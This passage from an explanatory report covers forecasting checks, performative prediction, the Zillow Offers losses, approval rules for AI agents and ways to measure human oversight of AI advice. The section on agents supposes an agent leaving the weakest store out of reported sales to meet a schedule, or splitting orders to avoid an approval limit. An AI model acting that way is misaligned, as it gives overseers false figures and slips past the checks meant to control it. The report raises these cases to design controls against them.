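| 2 | 6.2% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounded in month six, at 4.5. No month was two standard deviations below the forecast, so a rule applied to each month separately would probably have missed the problem. Sales also grew every month, which would make it easy to present the wave as a success.

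The CUSUM total never goes below zero, so strong early sales at new stores can't offset later shortfalls. If curious shoppers had pushed sales far above the forecast in the opening months, an ordinary sum would have built up a surplus that hid those shortfalls. The CUSUM total would still have been at zero when the novelty faded.

The last time the total stood at zero also gives an estimate of when the trouble began. Here that was before the first month, which suggests the forecast was wrong from the start. If the total had stayed at zero until month seven, the chain would look for a cause in month eight. Comparing the converted stores with unconverted ones would help show whether the format or the economy was to blame.

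### What a lower limit costs

A lower limit catches a real shortfall sooner but raises more false alarms. These figures come from an approximation that Bourazas gives, applied to monthly data with an allowance of 0.5:

| Limit | Average months between false alarms | Average months to detect a real shortfall of one standard deviation | Alarm in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | Month 6 |
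| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | Month 5 |
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 | Month 4 |

*xcusum.arl*, Knoth's manual page for a statistics program, lists published values close to these, including about 117 months between false alarms at a limit of 3.

The limit should depend on the size and timing of the next commitment. If each false alarm costs the chain $500,000 in delay and investigation, a limit of 2 would cost an average of about $310,000 over two years when the plan is sound, and a limit of 4 about $36,000. But if the $20 million second wave is due to begin in month seven, a test that takes 8.3 months on average to detect a moderate shortfall will often raise the alarm too late. The chain could then lower the limit or postpone the wave.

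The figures are based on the assumption that one month's error is unrelated to the next, which is doubtful for shops. A wet summer or a local factory closure can depress sales for months. Bourazas gives the example of a limit of about 3.5, which should produce one false alarm in 200 periods but produces one in 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to model how errors carry over from month to month and run the test on what remains. This restores the false alarm rate, but it can slow detection, since the model may treat part of a real shortfall as carry-over.

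The chain has only a rough estimate of the standard deviation from 12 past conversions. If the true figure were 3 percentage points instead of 2, the same six months of sales would bring the total to only 2.0, too low to trigger an alarm at a limit of 4. If the chain ran ten such tests on unrelated indicators, a limit of 4 would produce a false alarm about every 34 months.

### When a forecast changes its own outcome

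CUSUM compares results with the forecast, so it can't detect when a forecast came true because people acted on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

In the invented chain, managers might give more advertising and better staff to the stores with the highest forecasts. Suppose a certain store's sales would grow 4% without this help, and each percentage point of forecast growth attracts enough support to add half a point. With a forecast of $f$, actual growth is

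$$y = 4 + 0.5f$$

A forecast of 9% growth leads to actual growth of 8.5%. The analysts retrain the model on that result, and it forecasts 8.5%, which leads to growth of 8.25%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and actual growth converge to 8%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. At that point, the model accurately predicts the growth that results when people act on its forecast.

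An accurate forecast of 8% growth would pass every monthly check, even though half of that growth came from the extra support. Another store might have gained just as much from the same advertising. A store with a low forecast gets little help and grows slowly, so its forecast also seems right. The chain could end up with a well-calibrated model that is no use for choosing stores.

The general form of retraining, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets it out, is

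$$\theta_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_i)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current model and $D(\theta_i)$ describes the data that appear when people use it. The next model, $\theta_{i+1}$, is the one with the smallest average error $\ell$ on those data. At a stable point, retraining returns the same model. Another model may still have a lower error when each is measured on the data its own use produces. Even that model need not be good for the business, because a forecast could be extremely accurate and still reliably lead to decisions that ruin a store.

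Retraining settles when the model's influence is small enough. But if each point of forecast added 1.2 points of growth in the example, a forecast of 9% would lead to 14.8%, then to almost 22%, and so on until the advertising budget ran out. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that if the data contain a stable signal, retraining with a suitable constraint on the model converges to the direction of that signal, however strong the model's influence. For the chain, a stable signal might be a real link between local incomes and demand. A correct direction means that the factors have the right weights relative to each other, but the forecasts may still be too high or too low.

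The influence can also change. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later research, covers work on what happens when inaccurate predictions make people lose trust in the model. If the chain's managers stopped believing the forecasts, they would presumably stop using them to direct support, and the pattern in the data would shift again.

Some forecasts lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. If the chain's model warns that a store will fail and the manager saves it by cutting prices, the warning will look like an error in the records. Retraining the model on those records may teach it to stop giving such warnings. The retraining data therefore needs to include the record of overrides and interventions.

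To measure a forecast's influence, the chain could randomly choose some stores, hide the forecasts from their managers, and give those stores a standard level of support. If stores with the same forecast grow 4% with standard support and 8% with extra support, the extra support explains the difference. With ten stores in a wave, this test would detect only a large effect.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated estimate of a home's value called the Zestimate. In 2018 it began buying homes through Zillow Offers, a business that renovated and resold them. It announced the end of that business on 2 November 2021. The evidence points to at least three causes, although people often cite the case as an algorithm's failure.

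Zillow (2021) blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" and wrote down its inventory by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to take over. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021).

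Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. Zillow's offers involved further steps, so these figures don't measure the errors in the prices it paid, but they do show how hard the task was. Zillow was buying directly from owners and had to predict prices several months ahead. Owners are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a company whose errors average zero across all its offers can still lose money on the homes it buys.

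**Changed market conditions.** The housing market cooled while Zillow held the homes. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of homes under $250,000 matched the previous year's level in May but were 23% below it by September. In June, Zillow had changed the Zestimate to react faster to current trends. That helps while prices are rising, but a model that follows a boom closely may overestimate prices when the market cools.

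**Managers' decisions to buy more.** Investors who sued Zillow describe a programme called Project Ketchup, meant to catch up with competitors. They allege that Zillow added "overlays" that raised offers above the prices its algorithm and analysts had set, by an average of 4–8% between about June and August 2021 (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2022, an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington that recites their allegations). The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) gives the increase as up to 7% and adds the allegation that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates, so many turned down work and unsold homes piled up.

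No court has decided whether these allegations are true. The Ninth Circuit's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025) upheld the decision to let investors sue as a group. Zillow argued in that appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until later in November 2021, which implies that the overlays existed but does not show how large they were. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026) reports a trial date in September 2027, and Zillow (2026) was still asking the Supreme Court in August to take up the dispute.

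Zillow hoped to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the alleged overlays of 4–8% would come to roughly $16,000 to $32,000 per home. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per home before interest. Overlays of the alleged size could therefore account for most or all of the typical loss. But Zillow had concluded in the spring that it was underestimating price rises, so some increase may have been a reasonable correction at the time. Without the overlays, it would also have bought fewer and different homes.

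To divide the loss between the model and its managers, Zillow would need a record of the model's price, the final offer and the sale price for each home. Suppose the model priced a home at $380,000, a manager raised the offer to $400,000 and the home sold for $375,000. The model's error cost $5,000 and the override cost $20,000. If Zillow kept only the final offer, the whole $25,000 would look like a forecasting error, and engineers might spend months repairing the model when the override caused most of the loss.

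If the investors are right, people were in the loop throughout and made the results worse by raising offers across every market to meet a target. That is different from correcting the price of one house because of a leaking roof. A log that recorded reasons would have shown thousands of overrides in the same direction.

Zillow also had a threshold: its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, told investors that it wanted results per home to stay within 2 percentage points either way. In the second quarter of 2021 the result was 5.76%, a much larger profit than planned. The forecasts were off, even though the error made money. By November, Zillow (2021) expected results of between −5% and −7% for the fourth quarter. An indicator should therefore trigger a review when results are well above the planned range as well as when they fall below it.

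Zillow also bought homes faster than it could test its forecasts through resales. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, or more than three purchases for each sale. A limit that tied purchases to recent resales would have slowed growth, and managers presumably wanted the opposite.

Zillow closed its home-buying business late, but the case is a poor example of managers who could not abandon a failing strategy. The company still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it stopped. The Real Deal put the total loss at about $880 million, but Zillow said it sold the remaining homes faster and at smaller losses than it had expected.

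### Agents that carry out the plan

Zillow's managers could see the offers they were raising, but AI agents can carry out many steps before anyone reviews them. In the invented chain, agents might book builders, order shelving, change prices and write to suppliers. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them.

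Babak Hodjat of Cognizant, a technology services firm, told TechTarget that people there must sign off on agents' transactions that meet legal, regulatory or ethical criteria. As trust grows, the firm lets agents do more alone. For a strategy, the list should also cover actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and those that weaken oversight itself:

| Agent's action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read sales data or draft a report | None |
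| Move advertising money between stores | None within a monthly budget |
| Change a store's prices | None within a set range, with a person watching |
| Sign a builder's contract | A named manager, every time |
| Give a landlord notice on a lease | A named director, every time |
| Start the next wave of conversions | The board |
| Change a threshold, a spending limit or the log | Someone outside the project |

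Spending limits should apply to an agent's running total. If an agent needs approval only for orders above $50,000, it could place ten orders of $45,000 and commit $450,000 without requesting approval. Managers also need to know which actions an agent can undo. It can reverse a price change within minutes, but it can't take back a letter telling a supplier about the change.

Requiring approval for everything seems safer, but it spreads a reviewer's time too thinly. Suppose a manager has two hours a day for requests, and a proper check takes six minutes and finds 80% of wrong requests. The manager can check 20 a day and approves the rest unread. If 2% of requests are wrong, the daily averages are:

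| Requests | Wrong | Caught | Approved by mistake | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 80% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 20% |
| 240 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 4.48 | 7% |

The manager puts in the same effort and catches the same number of errors in each row, but the number approved by mistake rises 56-fold. In practice the manager may rush every check instead, which could be worse. Since 98% of requests are sound, approving one without checking it nearly always turns out fine, and each delay annoys a colleague waiting for the work. Approval can therefore become routine without anyone deciding that it should.

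Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget, makes a similar distinction between people who reason about the work and people who review outputs and click "approved". She and the others quoted offer experience and opinion but give no figures on how often reviewers approve agents' requests.

The remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and choose them by risk. Suppose the riskiest quarter of 80 daily requests contains three quarters of the errors. A manager who spends the same two hours on those 20 would catch 0.96 errors a day instead of 0.32. A person can check a small random sample of the other requests to see whether the risk sorting still works. Hodjat describes agents that watch other agents and call in a person when a transaction looks unusual. This can help with the sorting, provided the agents don't all miss the same errors.

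The agents that carry out the conversions shouldn't produce the figures used to decide whether to continue. An agent meant to keep wave two on schedule might leave the weakest store out of the monthly average because it was closed for two days. Sales figures for the CUSUM test should come straight from the tills, through a system the agents can't change.

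## Measuring whether human oversight works

A manager who checks every AI recommendation and one who approves them all unread can leave almost identical records, because most recommendations are sound. Telling the two managers apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and comparing how each manager handled those with how they handled the rest.

### Three levels of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm:

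- handover, in which people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence;
- error detection, in which people identify faulty output and decide whether to override it;
- synergy, in which people override faulty output and rely on the rest, up to the point where the person and the system do better together than either does alone.

Each level needs its own test. To test handover, the invented grocery chain could switch off its forecasting model for a week without warning and see whether the analysts can rank ten sites by hand, on time. Testing error detection requires cases where someone already knows the right answer. Testing for synergy requires scoring the person alone, the AI alone and the pair together on the same cases.

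Reviewers who can detect errors may still fail the harder test of improving on the AI's advice. A board that stops half of all bad plans but also rejects many good ones may get worse results than if it had followed the AI every time.

### Counting overrides

The number of overrides is the easiest figure to collect, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose two boards each review 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and each board overrides ten.

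| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden, out of 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Sound recommendations overridden, out of 80 | 1 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 10% |
| False override rate | 1.25% | 10% |

Both boards have an override rate of 10%, but Board B did no better than chance. Ten recommendations picked at random would include, on average, two wrong ones and eight sound ones.

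Reviewers may also look closely at only some of the recommendations. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that a hiring manager may weigh a successful candidate's profile and answers but reject another candidate on a low score alone. In an example it gives, software marks some candidates red and a manager "rubber-stamps" their rejection. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person approved them. The invented chain's directors could just as easily study the stores at the top of the ranking and ignore those at the bottom. The chain should therefore calculate detection rates separately for stores that the model wrongly favoured and stores that it wrongly ranked last.

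### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two reasons why reviewers might miss errors. They may have low sensitivity, meaning they cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, or a high decision threshold, meaning they have doubts but require more evidence before they act.

Suppose every recommendation leaves a reviewer with some degree of doubt. Wrong recommendations raise more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer overrides whenever the doubt exceeds the threshold, $c$. With $H$ as the detection rate and $F$ as the false override rate,

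$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[Z(H) + Z(F)\right]$$

$Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. For Board A, $Z(H)$ is −0.13 and $Z(F)$ is −2.24, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.1. For Board B, both are −1.28, so $d'$ is 0 and the board cannot tell wrong recommendations from sound ones.

The thresholds are nearly the same, at 1.18 for Board A and 1.28 for Board B. Both are well above zero, so both boards are reluctant to override. Telling Board B to be more critical would only make it reject more recommendations, both good and bad. It needs better information or different reviewers.

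Board A might gain from overriding more often. If its sensitivity stayed the same and it accepted a false override rate of 10%, it would catch about 80% of the wrong recommendations. With the figures from the property example, where a bad deal loses $10 million and a good one gains $4 million, the value of its overrides would rise from $86 million to $128 million per 100 recommendations. The best threshold is

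$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,G}{p\,L}$$

where $p$, $L$ and $G$ are the share of wrong recommendations, the loss and the gain from the review-value formula. For Board A this comes to 0.22, which is almost exactly where a false override rate of 10% would put it.

These formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of recommendation. They are also unreliable when there are few cases. If Board A had overridden no sound recommendations, its $d'$ would be infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding half a case to each count.

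### How a display can move the threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the way an AI presents its help changes people's thresholds. They analysed results from 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words that contained misleading clues. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

One group had no AI. Another saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Two more groups saw the recommendation with either an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. The remaining group had a "hypothesis-driven" display, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but made no recommendation.

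Neither accuracy, measured by the Brier score, nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the thresholds did. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with exploration tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The hypothesis-driven display lowered it by 0.09, which could easily be chance.

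In this experiment a hit meant spotting a theme, so lowering the threshold is like a board requiring less evidence to accept that a store will be profitable. Suppose someone has a $d'$ of 1 and themes are present in a quarter of the puzzles. Lowering their threshold from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of themes they spot from 25% to 37%, and the share of absent themes they wrongly accept from 5% to 9%. Their accuracy would only fall from 78% to 77%, so a test that measured accuracy alone would miss the change.

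Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but a lower threshold is not always worse. The group without AI was very cautious, and if missing a theme is as bad as inventing one, some of that caution was probably excessive. The evidence that the hypothesis-driven display is better than the plain recommendation is also weak, because their thresholds differed by only 0.10 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. The display's difference from the explained recommendation is much clearer, so a board has more reason to worry about a recommendation with a persuasive explanation than about one with no explanation.

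People with more knowledge of the task had better sensitivity but moved their thresholds just as much. But even they were lay participants solving word puzzles, so the result may not extend to directors. Participants also took longer with the hypothesis-driven display, spending 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

If reviewers record a judgement before they see the advice, as the procedure for the board paper requires, analysts can measure how the advice changed it. Two common measures are the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Neither shows whether the AI was right, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that the weight of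 advice described earlier doesn't either.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures of it, both of which use only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{all cases where only the AI was right at first}}$$

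$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{all cases where only the person was right at first}}$$

Suppose two of the invented chain's directors each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a refit will finish on budget. Each director and the AI are both right at first on 60 questions and both wrong on 8. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the director is right on 12. The two directors then respond differently to the AI's answers:

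| | Finance director | Operations director |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when only the AI was right | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Switched when only the director was right | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Agreement fraction | 89% | 89% |
| Switch fraction | 66% | 66% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 17% |
| Final answers that were right | 81% | 73% |

Agreement and switching are identical, but the finance director ends up slightly better than the AI's 80%, while the operations director loses most of the benefit of the advice. (Each of them was right 72% of the time alone.)

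The two better measures leave out the eight questions that the director and the AI both got wrong. A board shouldn't ignore those, because the directors and the model have both learned from suburban stores and may well make the same mistake about small towns. The detection rate includes shared mistakes. The finance director rejected 6 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, a detection rate of 30%, compared with a relative self-reliance of 50%.

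*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten measured relative AI reliance, and 13 measured over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so they provide little basis for deciding what score a competent director should reach. Many experiments also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, so surveying directors about their trust cannot replace checking what they did.

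### Seeded errors

All these measures require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and with real strategic advice that may not be clear for years. To avoid this delay, a tester can place a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a recommendation, check whether reviewers find it, and remove it before anyone acts on it. The ICO's *Human review* guidance suggests a similar exercise, "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with an AI receive deliberately misleading information.

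Much of the recent work on seeding errors has tested AI systems that review scientific papers. Those systems' scores do not apply to directors, but some of the test designs do. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) made four versions of each paper. One was clean, and each of the others contained four errors of different types, ranging from subtle to blatant. The clean copies measure false alarms. Without them, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that making good ones required deleting text as well as changing it. A test based on the invented chain could delete the sentence that says all 12 earlier conversions were suburban.

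A seeded error must also be a real error. *Tampered ML* (2026) checked this by having people compare an original research design with an altered one, without knowing which was which, and choose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If two outside experts can't agree that a seeded mistake matters, the chain should not count it against a director who let it pass.

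Placing false statements in papers that directors rely on is risky, and the chain would need some rules:

- The directors agree to the programme in advance, without knowing which papers contain errors.
- The head of internal audit keeps a list of the seeded errors and reveals each one before the vote.
- The board votes only on the corrected paper.
- No seeded error goes into accounts, contracts or anything else that outsiders rely on.

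Even with these rules, the $80 million conversion paper is a poor choice for a test because a seeded error could distract the board from a real one. Practice papers are safer. Suppose a committee of three directors spends 15 minutes on each of 40 two-page proposals, 20 of which contain an error. This takes 30 hours of directors' time and costs $15,000.

If the committee catches 14 of the 20, its detection rate is 70%, but 20 cases is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share, is

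$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.7$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the committee might be missing anywhere from half of such errors to one in seven. Catching 17 the following year would not be good evidence of improvement, because the interval for that result, 64% to 95%, overlaps heavily with the first. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 80 seeded errors.

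Suppose the committee also rejects 2 of the 20 clean papers, a false override rate of 10% with an interval of 3% to 30%. With the figures from the property example, the share of recommendations that must be wrong for the committee's reviews to pay for themselves could be anywhere from 2% to 22%. A test of this size can identify a committee that catches almost nothing, but it can't show whether a decent one is worth its cost.

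The overall rate also depends on how hard the seeded errors are. If ten were blatant and the committee caught them all, it caught only four of the ten subtle ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* cautions that its seeded errors may not match the natural mix, and the chain's may not either. The chain can reduce this problem by seeding mistakes copied from its own past papers.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested its AI checker on 90 planted errors, so its detection rate does not count errors that were already in the papers. Two reviewers working separately can roughly estimate how many of these existing errors they have both missed. If one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. Together they found 16, so they missed about four. This estimate is probably too low, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard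 for the other.

Reviewers may also behave differently when they expect errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer of company figures did more checking when its instructions gave a higher error rate. It caught a third of the planted defects when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. If directors respond the same way, a practice session full of errors will make them seem more careful than they are at an ordinary meeting. The session should at least give them no more time per paper than a real meeting does.

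### Professionals reviewing biased advice

Some faults are invisible in any single recommendation. If software favours men for jobs, each man it recommends may still look like a reasonable choice. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct this kind of advice. The participants were 1,411 people who work in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe their experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

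The researchers first had 528 members of the public, playing the part of applicants, add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train a "generic" AI model, which used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and a "fair" one, which left those two out. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with advice from the fair model, the generic model or no model. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Those with the generic model read in their instructions that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

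The professionals followed the two models equally often, and even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Bias in the AI's advice still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

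Professionals overruled the generic model in nearly half of these cases, but their overrides did not remove the bias because they were not aimed at it. An auditor might have concluded from the override rate that human oversight was working. The researchers had to compare choices across hundreds of people to find that the bias remained.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. They write that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more often when its advice matched those preferences. But in the detailed results, people's own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with either model or with none. A simpler explanation seems to be that the advice shifted everyone's choices in the same direction, and that people didn't trust it more when it agreed with them.

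Following the generic model may not have been a mistake. By the researchers' own measure, it was right about 91–92% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair model, although they did not check this on separate data. The professionals earned money by predicting well, so correcting the discrimination could have cost them some of it. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion for people with these incentives, but they don't show what reviewers would do if their employer counted discrimination as an error and rewarded them for catching it.

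In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice. An organisation that wants reviewers to correct accurate but discriminatory advice has to tell them so. The invented chain could then test its recruiters with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

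### Few decisions, late outcomes and luck

If a board makes two strategic decisions a year and 20% of the recommendations it receives are wrong, it would take 50 years to see 20 wrong ones. Even then, the board might not know which ones were wrong. Suppose 20% of plans are bad, and that bad plans succeed 40% of the time and sound ones 70%. When a plan fails, the chance that it was bad rises only from 20% to 33%, so most failures would be sound plans that had bad luck. To show that a change in oversight had raised the success rate from 60% to 70%, a company would need about 350 decisions before the change and 350 after it.

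Boards therefore have to rely on substitutes, and the closest to ordinary scorekeeping is a set of dated forecasts. Before and after seeing the AI's advice, each director writes down probabilities for events that will be settled within months, such as whether builders will finish the first wave of stores on time. Suppose the AI has a Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better, and the directors' average score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 after they see the advice. The advice has helped them, but their final estimates are still worse than the AI's. These scores measure only the forecasts the directors made, so they can't establish that the same people would be right about a new market. Nine directors answering the same 20 questions also provide much less evidence than 180 independent forecasts would.

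Comparing independent parallel judgements doesn't require knowing how the decision turned out. The chain could give four directors the evidence with the AI's ranking and the other five the same evidence without it, and have the two groups decide separately. If the four approve the plan and the five reject it, the ranking may have persuaded directors who would not have been persuaded by the evidence alone, although groups this small can also differ by chance. Agreement is harder to interpret, because an error in the shared evidence could mislead both groups.

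Parallel judgements can also show what a reviewer adds, once the outcomes are known. Amin and colleagues define the value of a source of information, $v$, as the amount by which it could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. They measure an AI's contribution by what it adds to the person's knowledge. The same reasoning in reverse gives the reviewer's contribution:

$$v(H \mid A) = v(A, H) - v(A)$$

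Here $H$ is the reviewer's information and $A$ is the AI's. By this measure, a director who forecasts worse than the model can still add a great deal by having information the model lacks, so a board that dropped every director with worse forecasts might lose the ones it most needs.

Reviewers can work through a dozen strategic decisions in a week by replaying past cases. An analyst takes old board papers, removes the names and asks the reviewers to decide. The analyst should choose cases for flaws that were visible at the time, such as a forecast based on the wrong kind of store, because a bad outcome may have been bad luck. The set also needs some sound plans, including a few that failed. A replay can show whether reviewers spot a known kind of flaw, but it doesn't reproduce the pressure of a real vote, when the chief executive is in the room and the company has already paid deposits to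 builders. Reviewers may also recognise the case, and a company's surviving papers may leave out some of its worst decisions.

Process audits examine how the board made the real decision, including what the directors knew and how long they had. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training or whether a stop button exists. It needs few resources, but an organisation can meet every item on it without catching any errors. An experiment can measure whether overseers find errors, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results.

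*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns the Act's oversight requirements into checks of this kind, such as checking whether an audit trail records the system's actions and decisions. For the store conversion, internal audit could check whether the directors made their first estimates before the board paper, how long the board spent on the plan, and whether the recorded reasons for any change include facts that were not in the paper. These checks test for four conditions: power, knowledge, self-control and intentions. Failing one is strong evidence that oversight didn't work, since a board that never learned about the suburban data could not have objected to it. Passing them all is much weaker evidence that oversight worked, because a well-informed board with plenty of time can still miss the problem.

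Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it in hindsight as the best possible. Before the board meets, the chain should therefore write down what the audit will check.

### A scorecard for the board

Internal audit should compile the scorecard, because the directors' own performance is on it. It should give counts and ranges, and it shouldn't combine them into one mark, since a good audit result could then hide a poor detection rate. Nor should it set a target for the number of overrides, which directors could meet by rejecting plans at random. For the invented chain, one year's results might look like this:

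| Measure | Invented result | What the board should do |
|---|---|---|
| Handover drill | Analysts ranked ten sites by hand in eight days; the limit was five | Schedule more forecasting by hand |
| Seeded errors caught | 14 of 20 (48–85%), but only 4 of the 10 subtle ones | Find out what the missed errors had in common |
| Clean papers rejected | 2 of 20 (3–30%) | Test again with more papers before changing anything |
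| Dated forecasts (Brier score) | AI 0.18, directors' first estimates 0.24, final estimates 0.20 | Require a specific reason for departing from the AI's forecast |
| Parallel judgements on the conversion | With the ranking, 4 of 4 approved; without it, 2 of 5 | Discuss the evidence again without the ranking before voting |
| Process audit of the conversion | First estimates predate the paper, but the suburban data appear only on page 140 | Move that fact to the first page and reopen the discussion |
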